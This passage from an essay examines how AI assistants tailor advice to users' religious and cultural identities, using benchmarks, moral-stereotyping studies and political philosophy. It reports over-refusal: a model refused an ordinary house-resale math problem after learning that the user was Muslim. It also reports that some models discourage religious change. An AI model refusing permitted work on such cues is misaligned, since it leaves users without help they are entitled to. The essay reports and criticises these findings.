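The researchers measured usefulness by accuracy on tests of school knowledge, mathematics and programming. They measured safety by how often a model declined requests that it was supposed to refuse. A *personalization bias* score summarized how much the results varied between identities:

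PB = √( average over identities of ‖f(u) − μ‖² )

Here f(u) is the model's pair of scores for identity u, and μ is the average pair for all identities. A result of 0 would mean that the identity made no difference. The result was 4.76 percentage points for Llama-2 70B, 1.91 for GPT-3.5 and 1.45 for GPT-4o.

Most identities made GPT-3.5 less accurate, while every identity made it safer by this measure. It may have scored as safer partly because it was more willing to refuse. In one example, once a model was told that the user was Muslim, it refused to solve a math problem about the profit from buying, repairing and reselling a house, and called the practice illegal and exploitative. One of the safety tests also counted telling a dirty joke as a failure, which seems strict if the user is an adult.

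These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the differences were already fairly small for GPT-4o. But the problem may persist. Elbadry and colleagues cite 2026 research in which cultural cues lowered models' accuracy on medical questions by 3 to 7 percentage points.

### How well models estimate a group's values

Most communities have no numbered standards like AAOIFI's, so an assistant that tailors its advice to them needs at least a rough idea of what their members care about. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tested how well language models capture what people in 48 countries care about.

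They compared models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people to a questionnaire on six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond, on the same scale from 1 to 5. They repeated each question ten times. The overall error for a country was the distance between the two sets of six averages:

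d = √( Σ (estimate for each value − survey average for that value)² )

The models tended to overestimate moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Among the six values, the models overestimated care and underestimated purity, which covers ideas of sanctity and degradation. If models make the same error when giving advice, an assistant that tailors its answers to a Moroccan user would give too little weight to purity.

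To check whether using English had caused this result, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages. The models again underestimated moral concern outside the West. Tests with Llama and Gemini models, and with a different theory of morality, gave similar results.

People took the survey online, so the participants may be better educated and more connected than other people in their countries, and the models may have been closer to the real national averages than the figures suggest. A national average also doesn't describe a religion, so Morocco's average is a poor guide to how a Moroccan Jew or a young atheist in Casablanca thinks about purity.

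Other studies have found similar problems. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a moral questionnaire for 19 cultural settings and found that their answers varied less between settings than people's own answers did. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that advanced models trained to follow instructions matched people's attitudes much better than older or smaller models did, but the match was still closest for Western countries.

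Zewail and colleagues treat what ordinary people reported in a survey as the right answer, while Elbadry and colleagues use what a body of specialists wrote. On a question like whether interest is allowed, where scholars forbid what many believers do, a model that is accurate by one measure would be inaccurate by the other.

### Who speaks for a community

AAOIFI is a sensible choice for a test of Islamic finance, but its standards don't reflect every Muslim's views. Malaysian regulators, for example, have permitted a paired sale and buyback that most scholars in the Gulf reject as disguised interest. To confirm that a control question had no distinct Islamic answer, Elbadry and colleagues told the experts to consider four schools of Islamic law, all of them Sunni. Yet one of the study's cues places the user in Tehran, where most people are Shia.

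In *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026), Raza Merchant, founder of the Shia assistant hyder.ai, says that general assistants have plenty of information about Islam but often lack the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. In response, he built hyder.ai around Shia sources and scholarship. When scholars disagree, it is supposed to make that clear and identify the relevant position, without presenting one opinion as binding on everyone.

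Unlike a general assistant, hyder.ai doesn't have to guess its users' religion, because they have chosen a Shia assistant. It won't give them a Sunni ruling just because Sunni Muslims, who make up about 85% of all Muslims, have written more. But "Shia" is also a broad label. Many Shia Muslims follow the rulings of one senior living scholar, and these scholars differ. A user asking about a mortgage may need to know what their own scholar permits, so even hyder.ai would have to ask whom they follow.

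Merchant is also describing what he wants the system to do, and Brown reports no test of whether it succeeds. A test of Islamic legal reasoning across seven schools of law, cited in *JaleesBench* (2026), gives some reason for caution. The best model was right 68% of the time and invented material in 21% of its answers.

Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion at Dalhousie University, also warned in Brown's article that a group that trains a model to represent its religion will influence how users understand it. Mosques and seminaries do this too, but their members usually know who is teaching them and can compare teachers. The user of an app may never learn which scholars its builder consulted or left out.

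Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press (*To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, ABC News, 2026) that scholars have spent decades arguing against the idea of religion as a set of principles separable from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways people live. He said the picture of religion as a rule book comes from religions with scriptures, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that extracts moral principles from every religion will favor religions that already look like rule books and distort the rest.

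The objection applies to all four sources of norms, since each has to turn a way of life into text. It has less force for the mortgage than for most questions, because Islamic finance has numbered rules, and a believer who wants to know who bears the risk before the sale is asking for one of them. But this makes Elbadry and colleagues' results more worrying, since most of the models they tested got the rules wrong even in a part of religious life that people have written down in detail. For how to mourn a parent or how much to defer to an older brother, there may be no standard to retrieve, and someone raised in the tradition would have learned the answer by watching others.

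Companies have started to consult religious people directly. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but it didn't list them, according to ABC News. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame who attended one meeting, was impressed by how seriously the company took the discussion. Such meetings can correct a developer's understanding of a religion, but the company still chooses whom to invite, and a community has no way to replace a representative it disagrees with.

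### What multi-faith benchmarks can check

Some religious leaders want outside tests of how models treat religions. In the speech *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*, Gong (2026), a senior leader of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, called for benchmarks that cover many faiths and check whether AI systems portray believers and their beliefs accurately, honestly and respectfully, without assessing whether those beliefs are true. Gong was promoting the work of the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), which built the AllFaith benchmark.

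Wingate and colleagues ran the simplest check, which is whether models mention religion at all when answering everyday ethical questions. Their test doesn't assess whether an answer is correct, so a response that sent a grieving Jewish widow to an imam would have received full credit.

A benchmark can also check whether models treat religions evenly. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports a test of 20 models on switching between 14 religious categories, including atheism and agnosticism. The researchers asked about switching in each direction and compared how encouraging the answers were. Every model was uneven, and the models were generally more positive about joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í Faith than about leaving them. The reverse was true for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. According to Baylor University, models from Anthropic and Meta were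 the least uneven, and xAI's Grok was the most.

The main advantage of this method is that it needs no view about which religion is true. But equal encouragement isn't always good advice. If people who leave one group usually lose contact with their families, an honest answer about leaving it will sound more cautious than one about leaving a group that lets people leave freely. A model could also treat all religions evenly while describing each of them equally badly.

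Accuracy is harder to test because someone has to write an answer key. CEFE-AI (2026) describes itself as "not an arbiter of a 'single truth'". That position works for facts all sides accept, such as what a published catechism contains. But when members of a religion disagree about what it requires, any answer key will favor some of them.

Benchmarks for a single religion usually take a side openly. Gloo (2026), a company that makes technology for churches, reported that Qwen3 235B's score on its Christian benchmark fell when the model moved from answers anchored in Christianity to more pluralistic ones. The same change might have raised the model's score on a test like Stray and colleagues', which rewards answers that people on both sides approve of. The Catholic Faithfulness Index (2026) discloses a conflict of interest, since its creator also makes TrueCatholic AI, an assistant it ranks.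 The Index publishes its questions and scoring rules, so others can repeat the test, but they would be using the same idea of what counts as faithful.

*FaithfulBench* (2026) is closer to the problem of tailoring. It tests whether a model's advice upholds the faith a user has professed. A high score would show that a model can follow a tradition when a user wants it to, but not that it should do so for a user who has only mentioned Ramadan.

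A consortium's membership also influences what it tests. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) reported that the four universities that founded CEFE-AI have Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish affiliations. None is Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist, although Islam was the most common subject of the roughly 70 million religion-related requests ChatGPT receives each week, according to an OpenAI analysis reported in Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026). Gong said in May that the consortium was working to include universities in the Middle East, India and East Asia.

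## Users who belong to several communities

Most people belong to several communities, so even an assistant that knew the norms of every religion and profession would have to decide which ones to apply. Suppose the user who mentioned Ramadan is an observant Muslim who works as an accountant in Rotterdam and is buying the house with a spouse who has no religion. The ban on interest counts against an ordinary mortgage. But accountants learn to judge a contract by its economic substance rather than its legal form, and by that standard the bank's mark-up in a murabaha purchase can look much like interest. The spouse doesn't object to interest, doesn't want to pay extra to avoid it, and must also sign the contract.

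### One affiliation among many

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Identity and Violence*, argues that a person's religion is only "one membership among many". He calls the opposite view, which places each person in exactly one group, the "solitarist" approach (quoted in Business Standard's *The plurality of identities*). Sen considers it "a good way of misunderstanding nearly everyone in the world".

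Sen gives Ibn Battuta, a fourteenth-century traveler from Tangier, as an example. Near Timbuktu, Ibn Battuta visited a Muslim judge and found him with a young woman, whom the judge introduced as his friend. Another host let his wife sit and talk with a male friend, and explained that people there considered such company part of good conduct. Ibn Battuta was so astonished that he never went back. All three men were Muslims, but they disagreed about how men and women should behave. Sen would rather ask how a religious person combines their faith with their other commitments. He thinks it is a mistake to begin by asking which of the three had the correct Islamic view. He does see uses for religious categories, such as choosing public holidays or protecting places of worship.

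Madva, Gasdaglis and Doberneck (2023), in *Duties of social identity*, describe Sen's alternative as a choice in two steps. A person first decides which of their memberships matter to them, and then how much each matters in a particular situation. For a French vegetarian living in the United States, being a vegetarian matters more at a dinner party and being French matters more at the consulate. An assistant that silently ranks the accountant's memberships makes decisions that Sen wanted to leave to the person.

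### Combinations that differ from their parts

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed how treating each membership separately can go wrong. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued over a layoff based on seniority. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The court allowed the women to claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It then found no sex discrimination because the company had been hiring women for years, although those women were white.

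Crenshaw concluded that the experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She compared discrimination against them to an accident at an intersection, which can be caused by cars coming from any direction or from several at once. But she didn't claim that being both Black and a woman always makes the experience distinct. In one case, a court refused to let a Black woman represent all the women at her company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. Crenshaw thought the court had exaggerated the difference between her and the other women.

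Her subject was discrimination, and moral outlooks may not combine in the same way, but the mortgage is a close parallel. In 1999, the European Council for Fatwa and Research, a private body of Muslim scholars, ruled that Muslims in Europe could take out an ordinary mortgage on a home they needed to live in if they had no interest-free alternative. Other scholars rejected the ruling. An assistant that combined a general Islamic rule with general Dutch practice wouldn't arrive at this ruling, because the scholars wrote it for people who are both Muslim and European. The user's profession could also lead them to an unexpected conclusion. After reading a murabaha contract closely, an observant accountant might decide that the mark-up is interest under another name and refuse both kinds of finance.

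### Judgments that change with the setting

People may also judge differently depending on which of their communities they have in mind. In the best-known experiments on this, described in 2000, Ying-yi Hong and her colleagues showed students in Hong Kong pictures of either Chinese symbols, such as the Great Wall, or American ones, such as Superman. The students then explained why one fish was swimming ahead of a group. Those who had seen the Chinese symbols gave more weight to the influence of the other fish. The researchers called this *frame switching* and argued that *bicultural* people, who have absorbed two cultures, can move between two ways of interpreting the same event.

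If moral judgments worked like this, the accountant could honestly give one answer about interest after Friday prayers and another at the office. An assistant could influence the answer by opening with a Ramadan greeting.

The evidence has since weakened, however. *Six preregistered replications of the cultural priming effect in Hong Kong* reports consistent failures to reproduce the effect, even when the language of the materials varied and the participants included older adults as well as students. The first experiment had 369 participants, and at least three of the others had more than 450. Hong Kong has changed a great deal since the 1990s, so its residents may no longer be bicultural in the way the original studies assumed. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* reports an effect there. But explaining a fish's behavior is very different from deciding whether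 to pay interest, so a developer shouldn't rely much on either result.

### Five rules for one house

An assistant that has noticed all of the accountant's memberships needs a way to combine them. The simplest way is to follow the most visible membership. If the accountant has just mentioned Ramadan, the assistant gives advice on interest-free finance. If the accountant began by complaining about the audit season, it discusses fixed rates and the tax deduction that Dutch homeowners can generally claim for mortgage interest, even though the accountant's priorities are the same in both conversations. This rule also ignores anyone the accountant hasn't mentioned yet, including the spouse, who may not come up until the couple is choosing a bank.

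**Following the strictest norm** means recommending nothing that any of the user's communities forbids. This excludes the ordinary mortgage. If the user audits banks, professional ethics may also rule out a loan on special terms from a bank they audit. The couple could end up with only one expensive provider, or keep renting.

The rule looks safe, but it leaves fewer options with every community it takes into account. Suppose that three communities each rule out 20% of the options, independently of one another. The share that remains is:

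0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If three communities each forbid 20% of the options, independently of one another, about 51% of the options remain. With five such communities, 33% remain, and with ten, 11% remain. Real prohibitions are unlikely to be independent. If the three communities forbid exactly the same options, 80% remain, and if they forbid completely different ones, 40% remain. These percentages also give every option equal weight, although a forbidden option may be the only one the couple can afford.

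A permission has no influence under this rule. The spouse's outlook forbids neither kind of finance, so it has no effect, and the spouse has to live by a religious prohibition they don't believe in. The 1999 ruling has no influence either, because stricter scholars disagree with it. If a community can require things as well as forbid them, there may be no options left. For example, the user's parents might expect a married couple to own their home when the only loan the couple can afford charges interest.

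**Assigning each area of life to one community** would avoid some of these conflicts. Religion could govern worship and food, the profession could govern money, and the couple could decide together about their home. But buying a house with borrowed money involves all three. The assistant would recommend interest-free finance, the cheapest loan or a talk with the spouse, depending on how it classified the question. The ban on interest is a religious rule about money, so an assistant that assigns money to the profession has already rejected that rule.

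Sen's example of the vegetarian is easier because the memberships matter in separate situations, such as dinner parties and consulates. He recognizes that memberships can also compete within one situation, as when a Londoner wants better public transport but also believes in low public spending. Madva and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, that people disagree about what a membership includes. Sen says that Muslims can choose many of their other values without compromising a basic Islamic faith, but for some Muslims, tolerance or intolerance of other views is part of the faith. An assistant that treats Islam as relevant only to prayer and food makes a similar assumption about what the religion covers.

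**Weighing the memberships** lets all of them count. Suppose the religious view and the household budget each get half the weight. On the religious view, the ordinary mortgage scores −100 and the interest-free purchase scores 0. On the budget, the mortgage scores 0 and the interest-free purchase scores −20 because it costs more. The weighted total is −50 for the mortgage and −10 for the interest-free purchase, so the interest-free purchase ranks higher.

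These scores have no common unit. If the mortgage scored −10 on the religious view instead of −100, it would win, with a total of −5 against −10 for the interest-free purchase. In both versions, the interest-free purchase ranks higher on the religious view and the mortgage ranks higher on the budget. The versions differ only in how much a religious conviction matters compared with a monthly payment, and neither Islamic law nor household accounting has a figure for that. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord set this problem aside by assuming a common scale.

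One possible solution is to rescale each view's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 100. The two options then tie at 50, since the method gives a grave sin and a moderate expense the same importance. Adding another option can also break the tie. Suppose the couple hears of a loan with harsh penalties that is twice as bad as the mortgage on the religious view and as expensive as the interest-free purchase. The ordinary mortgage is no longer the worst option on the religious view, so its religious score rises from 0 to 50, which breaks the tie in the mortgage's favor.

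| How the scores are set | Ordinary mortgage | Interest-free purchase | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious view gives the mortgage −100 | −50 | −10 | Interest-free purchase |
| Religious view gives the mortgage −10 | −5 | −10 | Ordinary mortgage |
| Both views stretched to 0–100 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| Stretched, with the harsh loan added | 75 | 50 | Ordinary mortgage |

A loan that nobody wants has decided how the couple should buy their house.

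The weights are also questionable, because if they have to add up to 100%, giving more to one membership means giving less to another. Madva and colleagues cite a study by the psychologist Isis Settles in which Black women who considered being Black important also tended to consider being a woman important. The finding suggests that people don't always experience their memberships as competing, though a membership's importance to someone's sense of self isn't the same as its weight in a decision. Madva and colleagues think many people try to integrate their identities, for instance by working out what their faith requires of them as a husband or wife.

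**Asking** leaves that work to the user, as long as the assistant asks about the house. "Have the two of you decided whether you're willing to pay interest?" includes the spouse and allows for an answer that the assistant couldn't predict from any community label. The couple may have agreed on an ordinary mortgage that they will pay off as fast as they can. "Which matters more to you, your religion or your marriage?" would make the user rank the two, which they may never have needed to do. Madva and colleagues discuss British Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when both militant Muslim groups and non-Muslim politicians pressed them to choose between their faith and their nationality. Some looked for ways to be both Muslim and British.

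The couple may also have no answer yet. The user might have come to the assistant for help working out what their faith requires, or might feel uneasy about interest without being able to say why. *Sen's Identities* criticizes Sen for leaving out such non-rational factors. The assistant also hears from only one of the two people who will owe the money, so "we'd rather avoid interest" may mean "I'd rather avoid interest". The assistant can then compare the options' monthly costs and the main religious objections to each, in a form the user can show their spouse. Asking is still the best of the five rules here, because one short question burdens the couple much less than the wrong contract would.

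### What models do with opposing cues

Elbadry and colleagues tested something close to this problem in their study of Islamic and Western finance. Ten of their openings combined conflicting cues, such as a Western name and a city in the Gulf. The last column of the table shows by how many percentage points each combination changed the share of Islamic answers, averaged over the twelve models in English. For comparison, the middle column adds up the changes that the cues produced separately, using the figures for men's names and for practices such as observing Ramadan.

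| Cues in the opening | Sum of separate changes | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Job at an Islamic bank, Western city | +59 | +51 |
| "I am a Christian", Gulf city, Arab name | +34 | +22 |
| Christian Arab name, Gulf city | +30 | +20 |
| Western name, Gulf city | +22 | +17 |
| "I follow no religion", Gulf city | +13 | +13 |
| Arab name, Gulf city, "I am a Christian" | +34 | +12 |
| Muslim practice, Western name, Western city | +21 | +11 |
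| Name such as Abdulrahman, Western city | +10 | +7 |
| Arab name, Western city | +1 | +1 |
| Name such as Abdulrahman, "I follow no religion", Western city | −2 | −9 |

A Gulf location often outweighed what users said about themselves. Christians, people with no religion and people with Western names got more Islamic answers if they lived in the Gulf. Location can be a good reason to change financial advice because it affects what banks may sell, but conventional banks operate legally in Saudi Arabia, so a Riyadh resident with no religion can choose an ordinary mortgage. Iran allows only Islamic banking, yet living in Tehran had about the same effect (+22) as living in a Gulf city (+24). The models were probably responding much more to a place's association with Islam than to which products are legal there.

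Elbadry and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that location overrides the user's stated identity. "I follow no religion" reduced the effect of a Gulf city from 24 points to 13, exactly what adding the two effects would predict. Most of the other combinations had a smaller effect than the sum. The comparison is rough because the researchers left out openings that didn't suit a question, so the averages cover somewhat different questions. Yan, Wu and Le found the same pattern in their movie experiments.

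On average, the models behaved as if weighing the cues, but with odd weights. A job at an Islamic bank kept most of its effect when the user lived in a Western city, perhaps because the opening still contained the word "Islamic". Two openings combined the same three kinds of cue in a different order, and their effects were 22 and 12 points. The order or the exact wording may have mattered, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

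The accountant in Rotterdam most resembles the user with a Muslim practice, a Western name and a Western city. That combination raised the average share of Islamic answers from about 20% to about 31%, less than half the increase from the practice alone. This doesn't show whether the models gave the accountant's faith too little weight, because the study didn't establish which framework any user would prefer. Even a model that added up the cues perfectly could miss a position specific to the combination, such as the 1999 ruling for Muslims in Europe.

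There is little direct evidence on users with mixed identities. Elbadry and colleagues invented short opening statements and had the models choose one of four answers, so the models couldn't ask a question or address two people with different views. Plum and colleagues point out that culture affects each person differently and isn't tied to a place. They add that current tests, which mostly cover factual recall or general safety, don't show whether models can reconcile conflicting norms. In a test closer to the Rotterdam case, the user would mention the job, the fasting and the spouse at different points in a long conversation, and researchers would record whether the model asks what the couple has decided.

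## Users who reject their community's norms

The couple in Rotterdam could tell the assistant what they had decided. Other users' cues contradict what they have decided. Someone may fast during Ramadan and have an Arabic name, yet see nothing wrong with paying interest, or no longer believe in God. Such a user is a *dissenter*, a person who belongs or seems to belong to a community but rejects some or all of its norms.

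Many people dissent from their community's norms. According to a Pew survey cited in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, about 35% of US adults have a different religious affiliation from the one they grew up with. That figure doesn't count people who stay in their religion but ignore one of its rules.

### Four kinds of dissenter

People who leave a religion usually keep the family, name and calendar that came with it. A former Muslim may ask what time the fast ends because her parents have invited her to dinner. People who have left may even write about religion more than those who stayed, perhaps because they are arguing with relatives. Suppose that 1,000 of an assistant's users grew up Muslim and 100 of them have left. In one month, 60 of the 100 who left and 270 of the 900 who stayed write about Islam. Of those 330 people, 18% have left, compared with 10% of the whole group.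 In this invented example, a message about Islam makes it more likely that the user has left. An assistant may also misjudge converts, since a new Muslim from a Catholic family may still ask about Christmas presents and a niece's first communion. In both cases, a wrong guess gives the user advice from a tradition they have given up.

A Catholic who goes to Mass every Sunday but uses contraception rejects a single norm. The assistant would be right about her religion and about the Church's teaching against contraception. But if she asks how to space her pregnancies and it offers only the methods the Church permits, she has to defend a decision she made years ago or look elsewhere. If she corrects the assistant, it could also wrongly conclude that she isn't Catholic.

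Reformers stay in their tradition but argue for a different reading of it. For example, a Muslim woman is writing a talk in favor of women leading men in prayer. She quotes the same texts as the scholars who disagree with her, so her messages contain stronger cues to her religion than most believers' do. If the assistant begins by explaining that Islam doesn't allow women to lead men in prayer, it takes her opponents' side and presents their position as Islam's. Suggesting a less restrictive religion would be no better, because she doesn't want to leave Islam.

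Some people can't dissent openly. A gay 19-year-old who lives with Orthodox Jewish parents might use the family laptop to ask how to prepare for a meeting with a matchmaker. He deliberately writes like an ordinary member of the community because his parents may read what he writes. If the AI assumes he is one, it will give him tips on making a good impression. It could do more harm by guessing correctly and revealing the guess on the screen, since he might lose his home if his parents saw it.

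As in the mortgage calculation, more evidence of membership helps none of these users.

### Preferences that defy the stereotype

*PersonaMem-v2* measured how well models do with people who don't fit expectations. The researchers had GPT-5 invent 1,000 users and give each of them preferences that were typical of someone like them, untypical or neutral. To check the labels, they showed a model a preference on its own and asked what sort of person probably held it. They then worked the preferences into chats about other things, such as a request to polish an email that revealed what the user ate. At the end, the user asked a question with four reasonable answers, only one of which suited them. The researchers also tested answers the models wrote freely.

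| Type of preference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Defies the stereotype | 33.0% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Another person's, which the model had to tell apart from the user's | 17.5% |
| Stayed the same | 40.1% |
| Changed over time | 35.4% |

When a preference defied the stereotype, the models did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four answers. The difference between preferences that stayed the same and those that changed is too small to rely on, because results for the changed preferences varied by about 10 points.

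The 17.5% figure is the most worrying for dissenters, although it too varied widely. People often ask an assistant to help with somebody else's words. A daughter who has stopped believing may use one every week to translate her mother's messages to an imam, and a model that attributes those messages to the daughter would wrongly record her as devout.

The benchmark tests preferences, not moral views. Most of the preferences concern things like food, travel and hobbies, and a person who dislikes spicy food doesn't object to others liking it. The users were imaginary, GPT-5 played a large part in deciding what counted as a stereotype, and all six models were OpenAI models from 2025. Training can improve the results. After reinforcement learning on similar questions, a small open model chose the right answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. But a model could raise this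 overall score mainly by doing better on users who fit the stereotype.

### Protecting a group and restricting its members

If models tend to miss dissenters, a developer has to decide how much that matters when most of a community is well served. In the 1990s, political philosophers debated a similar question about what happens to dissenting members if a state gives their community special rights.

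The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends group rights for minorities. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), he argues that a state can disempower a national minority without violating any member's individual rights. It can encourage outsiders to settle in the minority's region, redraw internal boundaries or choose an official language that the minority doesn't speak. Kymlicka therefore supports *external protections*, which shield a group from the larger society's decisions. He generally opposes *internal restrictions*, which limit the basic liberties of the group's own members, because he thinks people should be free to question and change the practices they grew up with.

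The distinction between external protections and internal restrictions fits an assistant fairly well. A default based on conventional finance violates nobody's rights, but it leaves observant Muslims to explain that they avoid interest. Mentioning interest-free finance works like an external protection. Telling a user that she can't take out an ordinary mortgage because she is Muslim is closer to an internal restriction, although an assistant can't forbid anything. But a sentence like "You'll need a loan without interest" can work as both, because it saves an observant user some trouble and puts pressure on a dissenter.

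In *Culture Constrains*, Halley raises a related objection to Kymlicka. When a tribe owns its land in common, this can protect the land from outside buyers, but it also constrains the tribe's members, even if no one intended it to. A developer who adds community norms purely out of respect can likewise restrict some users.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, thought that Kymlicka paid too little attention to restrictions within the home. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), she points out that a culture can give women every formal right and still control them at home through chores, expectations and lessons about whom to obey. Kymlicka values culture partly because a secure one supports people's self-respect, but Okin replies that "one's place within that culture" matters at least as much. Her examples include a girl in an ultra-Orthodox Jewish community who longs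 to study the Torah, which only men are allowed to do, and a boy there who has no interest in studying it but is a gifted musician.

Okin's argument applies to an assistant because users ask it about this private sphere. A young woman might ask whether to give up a university place to look after her grandmother, a choice her brother might never have had to face. If the assistant answers that family comes first in her culture, it repeats what she has probably already heard at home.

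Okin also asked who speaks for a group. In the talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (2001), she said that anyone claiming rights for a group should make sure its women have a say, not just its elders or men. Even that may not be enough, because older women often enforce the rules on younger ones. She explained elsewhere that older women's standing comes partly from having raised children who accept their roles. In a later article, Shachar adds that idealized images of women can become markers of a culture and help hide disagreement within it. A model that learns about a community from what its most prominent members publish could easily reproduce such an image.

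But Okin's view would also make a poor default. She held that one of the principal aims of most cultures is the control of women by men. An assistant that applied this view to every user would treat an Orthodox woman who is happy with her life as an unwitting victim. Assuming that she secretly dissents would stereotype her as much as assuming that she agrees with her community's norms.

### The right to leave

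Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, asks less of communities. He would give them no special rights but would mostly leave them alone, even those that treat some members badly, as long as people are free to leave. In a passage Okin quotes, he says a way of life is legitimate if the people in it are "prepared to acquiesce" in it.

Users can ignore an assistant's advice or close the window, but they can reject an assumption about their community only if they know the assistant has made it. If the assistant silently tailors its responses, a user who accepts an answer without complaint may not know that her neighbor got a different one.

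Kukathas's own example of immigrant parents who force a daughter into marriage also counts against tailoring. He says the community may try to live by its ways but has no right to expect the wider society to enforce its norms against her, and that the state should annul the marriage if she appeals. Okin objects that a family can make it very hard for her to appeal. If the daughter instead asks an assistant what to do, and it tells her that daughters in her community respect their parents' choice, a company from outside the community has sided with the parents. Advice isn't enforcement, but even Kukathas doesn't think the parents are entitled to that kind of help.

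In *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994), the legal philosopher Leslie Green argues that minority groups have minorities of their own, whose members keep their rights even if they could leave. A person who leaves can lose their family, their home and the beliefs that shaped their life, so staying doesn't prove that they consent to how the group treats them. Zucker, in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, lists women, children, LGBTQ+ people, members of lower castes and people with low incomes among those who may be in this position. The right to leave is also of little use to someone who wants to reform the group from within.

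How easily people can leave also affects how much influence they have while they stay. Okin takes this idea from the economist Albert Hirschman and applies it to marriage. If a husband can divorce more easily than his wife, he has more power in every argument they have. Similarly, a user has real control over how an assistant treats her if one sentence is enough to remove an assumption for good, but not if the assumption returns in the next chat.

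### How models answer people who want to leave

The conversion test in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* also shows how models treat people who want to leave a religion. The researchers told each of the 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion for life, now felt drawn toward another, and wanted to know the model's thoughts. They repeated this for all 182 possible switches among 14 religious categories. GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

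The researchers then calculated how unevenly each model treated joining and leaving:

Asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J<sub>r</sub> − L<sub>r</sub>|

R is the number of religions, J<sub>r</sub> is a model's average score when the user wanted to join religion r, and L<sub>r</sub> is its average score when the user wanted to leave it. If a model averaged 5 for users who wanted to join a religion and 3 for users who wanted to leave it, that religion would add 2 to the sum.

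Overall, models favored joining Catholicism and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses, but individual models differed widely. Buddhism was treated evenly on average because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it, while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two other models strongly disfavored it. Someone leaving Buddhism would therefore get a warmer answer from some assistants than from others. A model can also treat religions evenly without supporting people who leave them. Of six models examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed least in how it treated the various religions, but Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of religion in general, while the other companies' models tended to encourage them.

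A model can bring in the norms of the community a person is leaving. When a lifelong Catholic felt drawn to agnosticism, Llama 4 Maverick suggested exploring the doubts through prayer, scripture and talks with spiritual leaders. That may be good advice for a Catholic going through a hard time, but if the person no longer believes God hears prayers, it treats their decision as a problem for the Church to solve.

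The scoring seems reasonably reliable. Six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4 was within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. However, the raters came from the research group, and the instructions to GPT-5.4 described the task as detecting bias. GPT-5.4 also read Gemini's answers differently from the human raters when Gemini suggested combining two faiths. The researchers don't call every asymmetry a bias, because some religions don't seek new members and some demand far more of new members than others do.

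The study also provides little direct evidence about tailoring. Users stated both religions, so the models didn't have to infer them, and the researchers deliberately left out profiles and past chats. The results show how models treat people who are completely open about leaving a religion. An assistant with two years of a user's requests for Ramadan recipes in its memory might do better or worse.

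### Who bears the cost

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar studies what happens when a state lets a community run its own affairs. *Group Identity and Women's Rights in Family Law* (Shachar, 1998) begins with Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico who married a man from outside the tribe. Their daughter Audrey grew up on the Pueblo and spoke its language, Tewa. But the tribe accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, so Audrey wasn't a member. In 1978, the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. The decision made the tribe more independent of the state but harmed the women who had married outsiders and their children.

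A policy that makes groups more equal to each other can make some people within a group worse off, which Shachar calls the *paradox of multicultural vulnerability*. She distinguishes accidental harms from systematic ones. If a tribe opens a casino, some members may gamble away their savings, but the tribe's traditions don't determine which ones. If the tribe controls marriage and divorce, the harms fall on the same kind of person every time, usually women, because the rules treat them differently. In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, Shachar (2000) also describes the case of a Muslim girl in Israel whose parents weren't married. The religious court wouldn't recognize her father, and a civil court decided it had no authority over the question. The Israeli Supreme Court finally found a way for her to claim support under a secular law.

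An assistant has no legal authority, so nobody loses child support because of its advice alone. But Shachar's distinction shows that an average error rate can mislead. Suppose an assistant's tailored advice is right for 90% of a community's members. The other 10% may be different people each time if the advice is about restaurants, but the same women may be in the 10% repeatedly if it is about marriage, inheritance and who should stay at home. A developer should therefore check who gets the wrong answers as well as how many answers are wrong.

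### What communities are owed

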